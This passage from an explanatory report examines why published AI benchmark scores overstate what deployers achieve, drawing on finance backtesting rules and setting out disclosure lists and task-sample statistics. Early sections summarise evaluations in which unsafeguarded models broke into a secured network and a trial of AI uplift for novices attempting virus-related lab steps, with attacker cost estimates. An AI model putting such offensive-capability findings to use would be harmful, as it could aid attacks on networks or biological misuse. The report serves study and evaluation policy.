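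The models had no login details, but a mistake in the setup let them reach more internal systems than the institute had intended, as if they were attackers who already had a foothold. The institute's next version of the test will cover attacks from outside and attacks from a foothold separately.

The absence of security staff from the tests may matter most, because staff change the value of repeated attempts. If a model has a 30% chance of breaking into a network on each try and nobody is watching, it has an 83% chance of succeeding at least once in five tries. If each failure has a 50% chance of alerting staff who then lock the attacker out, the chance falls to 46%. A high pass@k is therefore a good guide to what an attacker can do against a copy of software on their own computer, but it overstates the danger to a defended network.

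The result shows that, under those conditions and without its safeguards, GPT-6.2 Astra can find and follow an unplanned route through a well-secured small network, with no human help and for the price of a cheap flight. The institute says this supports OpenAI's rating of both models as Critical. One of OpenAI's two criteria for that level is that a model can devise and carry out new attacks from start to finish against hardened targets when given only a high-level goal. There is some doubt about whether the models can do this from start to finish, because the extra access meant they never had to get in from outside. The result also doesn't show that they could avoid detection or do lasting damage, or that a customer could repeat the attack with the public version.

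The $168 cost would not be much of an obstacle for an attacker. The main difficulty would be getting a version of the model without safeguards, so the risk depends heavily on how well OpenAI's filters, vetting and security work, which Zero Energy didn't test.

GPT-5.6 Sol's failure is weaker evidence than the Astra models' success. The institute says that Sol might have got through with more time, more tokens or different prompts, and calls its results "a floor, not a ceiling". GPT-6 Astra looked less dangerous in Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, which includes attacks on real software and hardware at four levels of difficulty. The model solved 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium, 39% of the hard and none of the elite. The two results are compatible because finding flaws in a real product and finding a route through a company's network require different skills. But an assessor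 with only Irregular's result might have underestimated the model.

### Novices in a laboratory

The error can also go the other way, because a person has to understand and use what a model says. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI without safety filters, and the other 76 to use only the internet. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked alone on five tasks that together represent the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. They received goals but no protocols.

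The main measure was completion of the three core tasks. Four people with AI models (5.2%) and five without (6.6%) completed them, and the difference was not significant. Experts and skilled forecasters had expected completion rates of 27% with AI and 12% without. On benchmarks, leading models were already outperforming experts at planning and troubleshooting laboratory work.

Hong and colleagues suggest two explanations. Experts write the benchmark questions and know the right terms, while a novice may not know what to ask or notice when an answer is wrong. The models often gave incorrect DNA sequences and materials, and both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model. The participants may also have used the models poorly. Forty per cent never uploaded an image, although several of the tasks depend on what cells look like. But people who used the models more did no better at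 growing cells, so using them more might not have helped.

The trial can't rule out that the models helped, because so few people finished that it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The group with AI succeeded somewhat more often at growing cells (68.8% compared with 55.3%) and got further on 21 of 22 intermediate steps. A later analysis that pooled the tasks estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

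The bigger limitation is that the trial used models far weaker than those of December 2026, since most of it took place before GPT-5 came out. The participants also had no harness built for laboratory work, and a real attacker might have some training, a partner or more than eight weeks. In other ways the trial was easier than reality, because Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory and materials and simplified some tasks. They warn against using the results as a worst-case estimate. The trial is good evidence that novices in 2025 got much less from the models than benchmark scores suggested, but it provides little evidence about experts or current models.

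A developer who relied on the benchmarks would have overestimated how much help these novices got, but relying on the trial could lead to badly underestimating what a trained biologist might get from a 2026 model. In Zero Energy, by contrast, the model did all the work, so the result did not depend on how well a person could use it.

### Luck and weak elicitation in one evaluation

Reporting only the best of several results can inflate a score, but the score may still be too low for an assessor who needs to know what an attacker could achieve. Suppose an evaluator tries ten configurations on 50 hacking tasks and publishes the best result. If each configuration has a true success rate of 40%, the standard error of each result is 6.9 points, and if the errors are independent, the best result will average about 51%. If a well-funded attacker could reach 65% with a harness that the evaluator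 never tried, a published score of 51% is 11 points above the true rate of the configuration that produced it and 14 points below the attacker's rate.

Backtest overfitting and weak elicitation can therefore partly cancel out, but nobody should count on it. If the evaluator tests the winning configuration on new tasks, the score will fall to about 40%, which is more accurate for that configuration but further from the attacker's 65%. The evaluator still needs this retest to tell whether its attempts at better elicitation are working.

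Selecting which results to report matters less when the question is whether a model can do something at all. One confirmed break-in shows that the model can break in, even if the evaluators picked it from 100 attempts. Selection matters more for speed, cost and reliability. Constantin's headline figure of five hours comes from the fastest of GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 runs. That run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, while the median run took almost three times as long and cost more than three times as much.

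The fastest run still matters to an attacker, who could start 12 copies at once and stop them all when the first one succeeds. At the median run's rate of about $11 an hour, that would cost roughly $700. On an unmonitored network, five hours is therefore a realistic estimate for an attacker who spends $700, but one who spends $50 on a single run would need luck to finish that quickly. A security team would also notice 12 simultaneous intruders much more easily than one.

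### Which result to publish

Some evaluators want to publish the result of the strongest elicitation they can manage. That result is useful for deciding whether to release a model, because an attacker needs only one configuration that works. But the strongest test may include things most attackers don't have, such as a version of the model without safeguards, and readers may mistake the result for what any member of the public could do.

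Others would put more weight on tests of ordinary use, such as the biology trial. These tests give a better idea of how many people could cause harm today. Their results can go out of date as soon as someone releases a better harness, and a trial that takes eight weeks to run and several months to analyse will usually cover old models. They also leave out skilled attackers, who are rare but may cause most of the serious harm.

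It is better to publish both and state what the attacker has in each case. McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting a range of budgets partly for this reason, but money is only one of the resources that matter. Zero Energy's $168 means little unless readers know that the model started with a foothold, had no safeguards and faced no human defenders. A fuller evaluation might give separate results for a novice using the public version, a criminal with hacking experience and $10,000, and a state team with stolen weights and a year to work on them.

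This would take more resources than a single test, and the last of those results would be partly guesswork, since no evaluator can spend a year on every model before release. A developer could start with the strongest attacker it has the means to imitate. If that test finds no dangerous skill, even after allowing a reasonable margin for error, weaker attackers are unlikely to be a problem, and the developer can skip the tests that imitate them. If it does find one, the other tests show who could use that skill and which safeguards would stop them.

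## Reporting rules and how a deployer can measure the gap

American investment advisers can't advertise a backtest as freely as AI developers advertise a benchmark score. Since November 2022, advisers have had to follow the Marketing Rule of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which restricts how they advertise hypothetical performance. Hypothetical performance means results that none of the adviser's portfolios achieved, including backtests, model portfolios and projected returns.

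An adviser that advertises such results needs policies to ensure that the results are relevant to the finances and aims of the intended audience. A backtest is therefore hard to justify in an advertisement for the general public, whose finances the adviser doesn't know. The adviser also has to explain its assumptions and the risks of relying on the results.

The rule also covers actual returns. An adviser that shows a return before fees must show the return after fees at least as prominently, over the same period and by the same method. It must give results for one, five and ten years, except for private funds, so it can't show only its best period. It also can't leave out similar portfolios if doing so would make the results look materially better.

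The SEC's *Marketing Compliance* (2026), a set of staff answers with no legal force, applies the same-method requirement to private funds that buy investments with borrowed money and collect cash from investors later. An adviser can't calculate the return before fees from the purchase date and the return after fees from the date investors put in cash, because the two figures would cover different periods. OpenAI's launch page for GPT-6 Astra compared scores from different harnesses, so it would fail a similar requirement for AI.

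The CFA Institute's *Global Investment Performance Standards (GIPS®) for Firms* (2019) is voluntary but stricter about backtests. A firm that follows it must calculate performance from assets it actually manages, after trading costs, and can't join a backtest to a later live record. The firm must first report at least five years of results, or its whole history if that is shorter, and build up to ten.

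Firms group portfolios with similar strategies into composites. They must keep a closed composite on their published list for at least five years, so a failed strategy can't disappear as soon as the firm abandons it. A firm also can't claim to comply "except for" a requirement it doesn't meet. Outside verification is optional, though the CFA Institute strongly recommends it.

An AI developer that followed the same principles would report the score of the version it sells at least as prominently as the score of an internal version. It would also keep reporting a benchmark after a new model did badly on it.

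### Recording every trial

These rules apply mainly to the finished result. *A Backtesting Protocol in the Era of Machine Learning* (Arnott, Harvey and Markowitz, 2018) covers the search that comes before it. Its first example is a deliberately absurd strategy that buys shares whose ticker symbol has S as its third letter and short-sells those with U. The strategy did well on New York prices from 1963 to 1988 and even better from 1989 to 2015, earning nearly 6% a year. Among thousands of letter combinations, a few will do well in both periods by luck, so passing one test on later data doesn't prove much.

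Their protocol has seven parts, which cover motivation, multiple testing, data, validation, changing markets, complexity and research culture. The table gives the main points, with AI counterparts adapted here:

| Backtesting protocol | Counterpart for an AI configuration |
|---|---|
| Have an economic reason before testing | Write down why a change should help before running it |
| Record every strategy tried, and how similar they are | Log every configuration, including the abandoned ones |
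| Fix the data in advance and keep awkward observations | Fix the task list in advance and keep awkward tasks |
| Deduct trading costs | Report the cost per task |
| Don't revise a model after a failed test and then reuse that test | Get new tasks after a failed final test |
| Prefer a simple model unless a complex one wins clearly | Prefer a simple harness on the same terms |
| Reward good research, not winning backtests | Don't judge staff by the benchmark score |

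Recording trials is hard because the number of tests a researcher runs can depend on their order. Suppose a researcher lists 20 variables, finds that the first one works, and stops after one test. Another researcher testing the same list in a different order might have needed all 20. Arnott and colleagues would hold both to the stricter standard for 20 tests. An AI developer should likewise report both how many configurations it planned to try and how many it ran.

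AI developers can follow part of this protocol more fully than investors can. Arnott and colleagues argue that only live trading provides a true out-of-sample test. That takes years, whereas an AI evaluator can write new tasks in a few weeks.

### What benchmark papers disclose

In *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) started from two reports whose SWE-bench Verified scores for nominally the same model differed by about ten points. After an afternoon with both reports and the benchmark's code, they still couldn't tell which score to cite.

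They then audited the papers that introduced eight agent benchmarks, including SWE-bench and GAIA, and four older benchmarks that don't involve agents. For each of five kinds of information, a paper scored 1 for full disclosure, 0.5 for partial disclosure and 0 for none:

| Information | Agent benchmarks | Older benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark version, tasks used and grader | 0.56 | 1.00 |
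| Harness, tools, stopping rule and environment | 0.44 | Not applicable |
| Model and sampling settings | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Cost | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Number of failures of each type | 0.31 | 0.62 |
| Average | 0.38 | 0.66 |

The agent papers fell furthest behind on cost and on identifying the exact benchmark. None of the eight disclosed what it cost to run the models. Moghadasi and Ghaderi suggest that the agent papers did worse partly because the harness counts towards their average, but their figures don't support this, since the agent average would fall slightly, to 0.36, without the harness.

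The harness scores also reflect a strict standard, since full marks required a paper to identify its test environment by a digital fingerprint that changes whenever the software does. Several papers gave only a label, which the owner can later attach to different software. That is a fair reason to withhold full marks, but a paper that scored 0.5 may still contain most of what a deployer needs.

One auditor scored all the papers in a single pass, and had to score two from their abstracts and code repositories. The audit covers the papers that introduced the benchmarks, some of them several years old, rather than companies' launch reports. But McFadyen and colleagues' survey of 61 sources, described earlier, found the same lack of cost reporting.

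Moghadasi and Ghaderi found omissions but no false statements. They recommend that harnesses automatically save the settings of every run, and they supply a template for recording them. This is sensible because the software already has most of the information, and people often forget to write it down.

ARC Prize's practice of publishing both Standard and Provider Adapter scores resembles the rule on returns before and after fees. ARC Prize labels each result and documents both methods in its public testing code and policy. The parallel isn't exact, because every investor pays fees, while some deployers can get the higher ARC-AGI-3 score.

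### Which AI rules are binding

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods and document the results for the European Commission's AI Office. It also requires developers of general-purpose models to give firms that build on their models enough information to understand what the models can and can't do. But the minimum information the Act lists for these firms doesn't include benchmark scores or the conditions under which they were obtained.

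The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, from July 2025, is voluntary, but developers can follow it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter is unusually specific about elicitation. It asks developers to match what realistic attackers could do, and to test with tools and harnesses like those the model will have in use. Developers report the details to the AI Office and publish summaries only where these help to manage serious risks, so a deployer may never see the details.

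STREAM, which Tegan McCaslin and colleagues proposed in 2025, is a standard for public reports on tests of AI models' chemical and biological capabilities. Developers who follow it explain how they built the test, which model version they used, how they elicited the model's abilities and how people performed on the same questions. No law requires developers to use STREAM, which comes with a three-page template.

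In the United States, NIST's guidance is voluntary too. Its January 2026 draft on automated benchmarks covers choosing a benchmark, running it, and analysing and reporting the results. NIST wrote it for deployers as well as developers and outside testers. In November, the agency asked for comments on another draft, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). SI stands for Super Intelligence, the US government's current name for AI, and uplift is the improvement in what people can do with a model's help.

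The international guide from NAAIMES excludes agent tests because harness design, reliability and the test environment raise further problems. It refers readers to NIST's draft and other work for these. Deployers also have the most trouble matching published scores on agent tests.

| Rule or guidance | Binding? | Who receives the details |
|---|---|---|
| SEC Marketing Rule | Yes, for investment advisers it covers | Clients and prospective clients |
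| GIPS | No, but a firm that claims compliance must meet every requirement that applies to it | Prospective clients |
| EU AI Act | Yes, for developers of general-purpose models | Mainly the AI Office |
| EU code of practice | No | The AI Office, with some public summaries |
| STREAM | No | The public |
| NIST drafts | No | Whoever reads the evaluator's report |

Voluntary guidance can still have practical force. The Box Commons' *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026) points out that evaluation results increasingly inform regulatory compliance and insurance. A large customer can also require disclosures from the developer by contract, even if the law doesn't require them.

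### A short disclosure list

Eight items would cover most of the causes of shortfall. The list is an adaptation made here, and the second column fills it in for the hypothetical developer that reported 74% on 200 bugs, with some new details invented:

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Exact model version | Internal version, without the public filters |
| Harness | The developer's own, release 3.2, with code search and test running |
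| Prompts | Two pages of standing instructions, printed in full |
| Budget and cost | Maximum effort and several candidate fixes, at $12 per bug |
| Number of configurations tried | Eight, all on the same 200 bugs |
| Selection rule | A program chose each fix, and the developer published the best configuration's score |
| Results for each task | Right or wrong for every bug in each of five runs |
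| Can customers buy the same setup? | Effort setting yes, model version and harness no |

The firm could tell from the last line alone that it can't fully reproduce the 74%, and from the fifth and sixth that the figure is probably due in some part to luck. The developer could also give the scores of the other seven configurations, so that readers could estimate how much luck contributed.

Results for each task are the most useful item for anyone with time to analyse them. From the 1,000 marks in the example, a reader could calculate pass@k or all-k success for any k up to five. The firm could also see which bugs the developer's setup fixed but its own didn't, and start looking there for the cause of the gap.

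### Reasons for withholding information

Developers have some good reasons not to publish everything. A harness may have taken months to build, and competitors could copy it. Full transcripts can reveal answers to benchmark questions, which then enter the training data of later models. Rivals can train models on published transcripts. Transcripts of hacking or biology tests may be dangerous to release. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from the Canadian government department ISED, notes that disclosure practices vary because evaluators have different positions and interests.

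Most of these objections apply to only part of the list. A developer can report how many configurations it tried without revealing how any of them works. It can publish a score for each task without the transcript, and if the test is secret, it can identify the questions by number. Moghadasi and Ghaderi's template accepts a digital fingerprint in place of the system prompt. The fingerprint doesn't reveal the prompt, but an auditor who later receives the prompt can confirm that it matches.

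A confidential audit could cover the rest. The auditor would read the logs, count the trials, rerun a sample of tasks and publish a short statement, such as "the developer tried 45 configurations, and the published one scored 3 points above their average." GIPS verification is a partial precedent. The verifier checks an investment firm's procedures for calculating and presenting performance across the whole firm, so the firm can't submit only its best portfolio.

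Key AI companies have committed to giving outside evaluators access to their operations, according to Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026). Access alone isn't enough, because an auditor who sees only the logs the developer selected could miss the abandoned trials. Lin and colleagues describe the same tension in self-driving cars, where the operator has the most complete data and also an interest in the conclusion. They want operators to disclose their definitions and methods, and independent researchers to repeat the analysis where they can.

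An audit can show that a developer reported its score honestly, but it doesn't give customers the harness. A developer that keeps its harness secret could also publish a score from an open harness that customers can download. Outside tests on unseen tasks also help because the developer can't tune its model to them. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) describes a programme in which NIST supplies exclusive data to grade models in selected areas.

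### A deployer's own test

Even without better disclosure, a deployer can measure its own results, and often part of the shortfall from reported scores, by testing carefully on a few hundred tasks.

A deployer should begin by testing the model on its own work. A software firm, for example, could draw a random sample of the bugs its engineers closed in the past six months, instead of the ones they remember, which are probably the strangest. For each bug, it would restore the code to its state before the fix and delete the later history so that the model can't look up the answer. The sample can still be skewed, because company records include only what people chose to log. If engineers don't file reports for bugs they can fix in five minutes, the sample will be harder than the real work.

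Before running anything, the firm should set some tasks aside for the final choice and decide what counts as a success. If people judge the fixes, they shouldn't know which setup produced each one.

Next, the firm should try to reproduce a published result on public tasks. If the developer's harness isn't available, it can use an open harness that has a published score for the same model. A large gap at this stage probably means a fault in the installation or the host, such as an effort setting that never reaches the model. Finding that fault now can save the firm from spending weeks comparing prompts on a faulty setup.

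The firm can then move from the reproduced setup to its own by changing one element at a time. If it changes the harness, prompt and effort together and loses 11 points, it won't know which change to undo. The effect of each change on the score can depend on the order of the changes, which the firm can allow for with the Shapley averaging described earlier.

The firm should also repeat the runs and alternate between the setups, so that a fault at the provider affects both about equally. If it tests one setup on Monday and the other on Thursday, a fault on Thursday will look like a difference between the setups.

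### Comparing results task by task

Suppose the firm runs its 200 public bugs once at the default effort setting and once at maximum effort, with everything else the same:

| | Fixed at maximum effort | Not fixed at maximum effort |
|---|---|---|
| **Fixed at default effort** | 106 | 10 |
| **Not fixed at default effort** | 18 | 66 |

The scores are 58% at default effort and 62% at maximum. The two runs agree on 172 bugs, so the evidence for which setting is better comes from the other 28, which split 18 to 10 in favour of maximum effort. The difference of 4 points has a standard error of 2.6 points. The 95% confidence interval therefore runs from about −1 to +9 points, and the firm can't yet tell whether maximum effort helps.

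It can work out in advance how many tasks it needs. Let D be the share of tasks on which two setups disagree, and δ the true difference between their scores. On each task, the difference is +1, 0 or −1, and its variance is D − δ². The number of tasks required is about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (D − δ²) / δ²

The 1.96 comes from a two-sided test at the 5% level, which means that two equally good setups will appear different only 5% of the time. The 0.84 gives the test 80% power, or an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. For a difference of 5 points between setups that disagree on 20% of tasks,

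n = 7.84 × (0.20 − 0.0025) / 0.0025 ≈ 620.

The requirement falls quickly as the difference grows:

| True difference | Disagree on 10% of tasks | Disagree on 20% | Disagree on 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 306 | 620 | 934 |
| 10 points | 71 | 149 | 228 |
| 16 points | Impossible | 53 | 84 |

Comparing the setups on the same tasks greatly reduces the number of tasks needed. If the firm instead gave each setup its own random sample and the true scores were 60% and 65%, it would need about 1,470 tasks for each. A firm that doesn't know how often its setups disagree can estimate the rate from a small pilot.

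Running each task several times can reduce the number of tasks needed, but only up to a point. Suppose two setups disagree on 20% of 50 tasks, and half of the variance comes from the model answering differently from run to run. The standard error of the difference between their scores is 6.3 points with one run of each setup and 4.9 with five. Even with unlimited runs it would still be 4.5, because a different set of 50 tasks might favour the other setup.

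That last part matters if the firm wants to predict its results on future work. If it only wants to explain a shortfall on a fixed benchmark, enough repeats can remove nearly all of the error, because the tasks are the same for everyone. Common benchmark analyses confuse different notions of performance, according to NIST's *New Report* on statistical models. The full publication applies one such model to 22 language models on three benchmarks. NIST found that this statistical method could estimate accuracy beyond the test questions and measure uncertainty more efficiently than simpler methods.

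### What a firm can learn from 50 tasks

Many firms don't have 620 suitable tasks, or the staff to grade them. With 50 tasks, and setups that disagree on 20% of them, a firm can reliably detect only a difference of about 17 points or more. At least nine of the ten tasks in disagreement have to favour the same setup for the result to be significant, because a split of eight to two could easily be chance.

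If the true difference is 5 points, the firm has about a one-in-ten chance of a significant result. Any significant result would show a difference of at least 12 points, more than twice the true one. A small firm that finds a large improvement should therefore expect a smaller one in practice.

Fifty tasks are enough to find a broken setup. A fault that affects 5% of tasks has a 92% chance of appearing at least once, and an engineer can read all 50 records in a day or two. The engineer may find that the model keeps running out of output tokens, or that a tool returns an error every time. These problems are often easy to fix, and finding them doesn't require a significance test.

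The firm can also learn what each setup costs. A few runs are enough to reveal cost differences as large as those Alier Forment and colleagues found between harnesses. If 50 tasks don't show which of two setups is more accurate, but one costs a tenth as much, the firm should usually choose the cheaper one, except for work where a small difference in accuracy is worth a great deal.

A small firm can supplement its own tasks with public ones. It might compare two harnesses on several hundred public bugs, then use its 50 private bugs to check that the result isn't wildly different on its own code. This works best when the public tasks resemble the firm's work.

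### Overfitting a private test

A deployer that tries many prompts can overfit its own test, just as a developer can overfit a public one. Suppose the hypothetical firm, which fixes 45% of its own bugs with its old prompt, tests 20 new prompts on 50 of its bugs, and none is any better than the old one. Each score has a standard error of 7 points, and if the scores have a correlation of 0.7, the best of the 20 will average about 52%. The firm would believe it had gained 7 points, but its engineers would see no improvement.

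The unseen tasks guard against this, provided that the firm uses them only once, to compare the best new prompt with the old one.

Stopping early causes a similar problem. If two setups are equally good, and the firm checks a 620-task comparison at five evenly spaced points and stops at the first significant result, its chance of a false positive rises from 5% to about 14%. The firm should choose the number of tasks in advance or use a statistical method designed for repeated checks.

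A firm with only 50 tasks shouldn't split them, because 25 would be too few either to choose a setup or to test it. It can instead compare only two or three setups that it has reason to expect will work, using all 50 tasks, and then test the best one on the next month's bugs. A software firm gets new bugs every week, and a model whose training ended before those bugs appeared can't have memorised the fixes.
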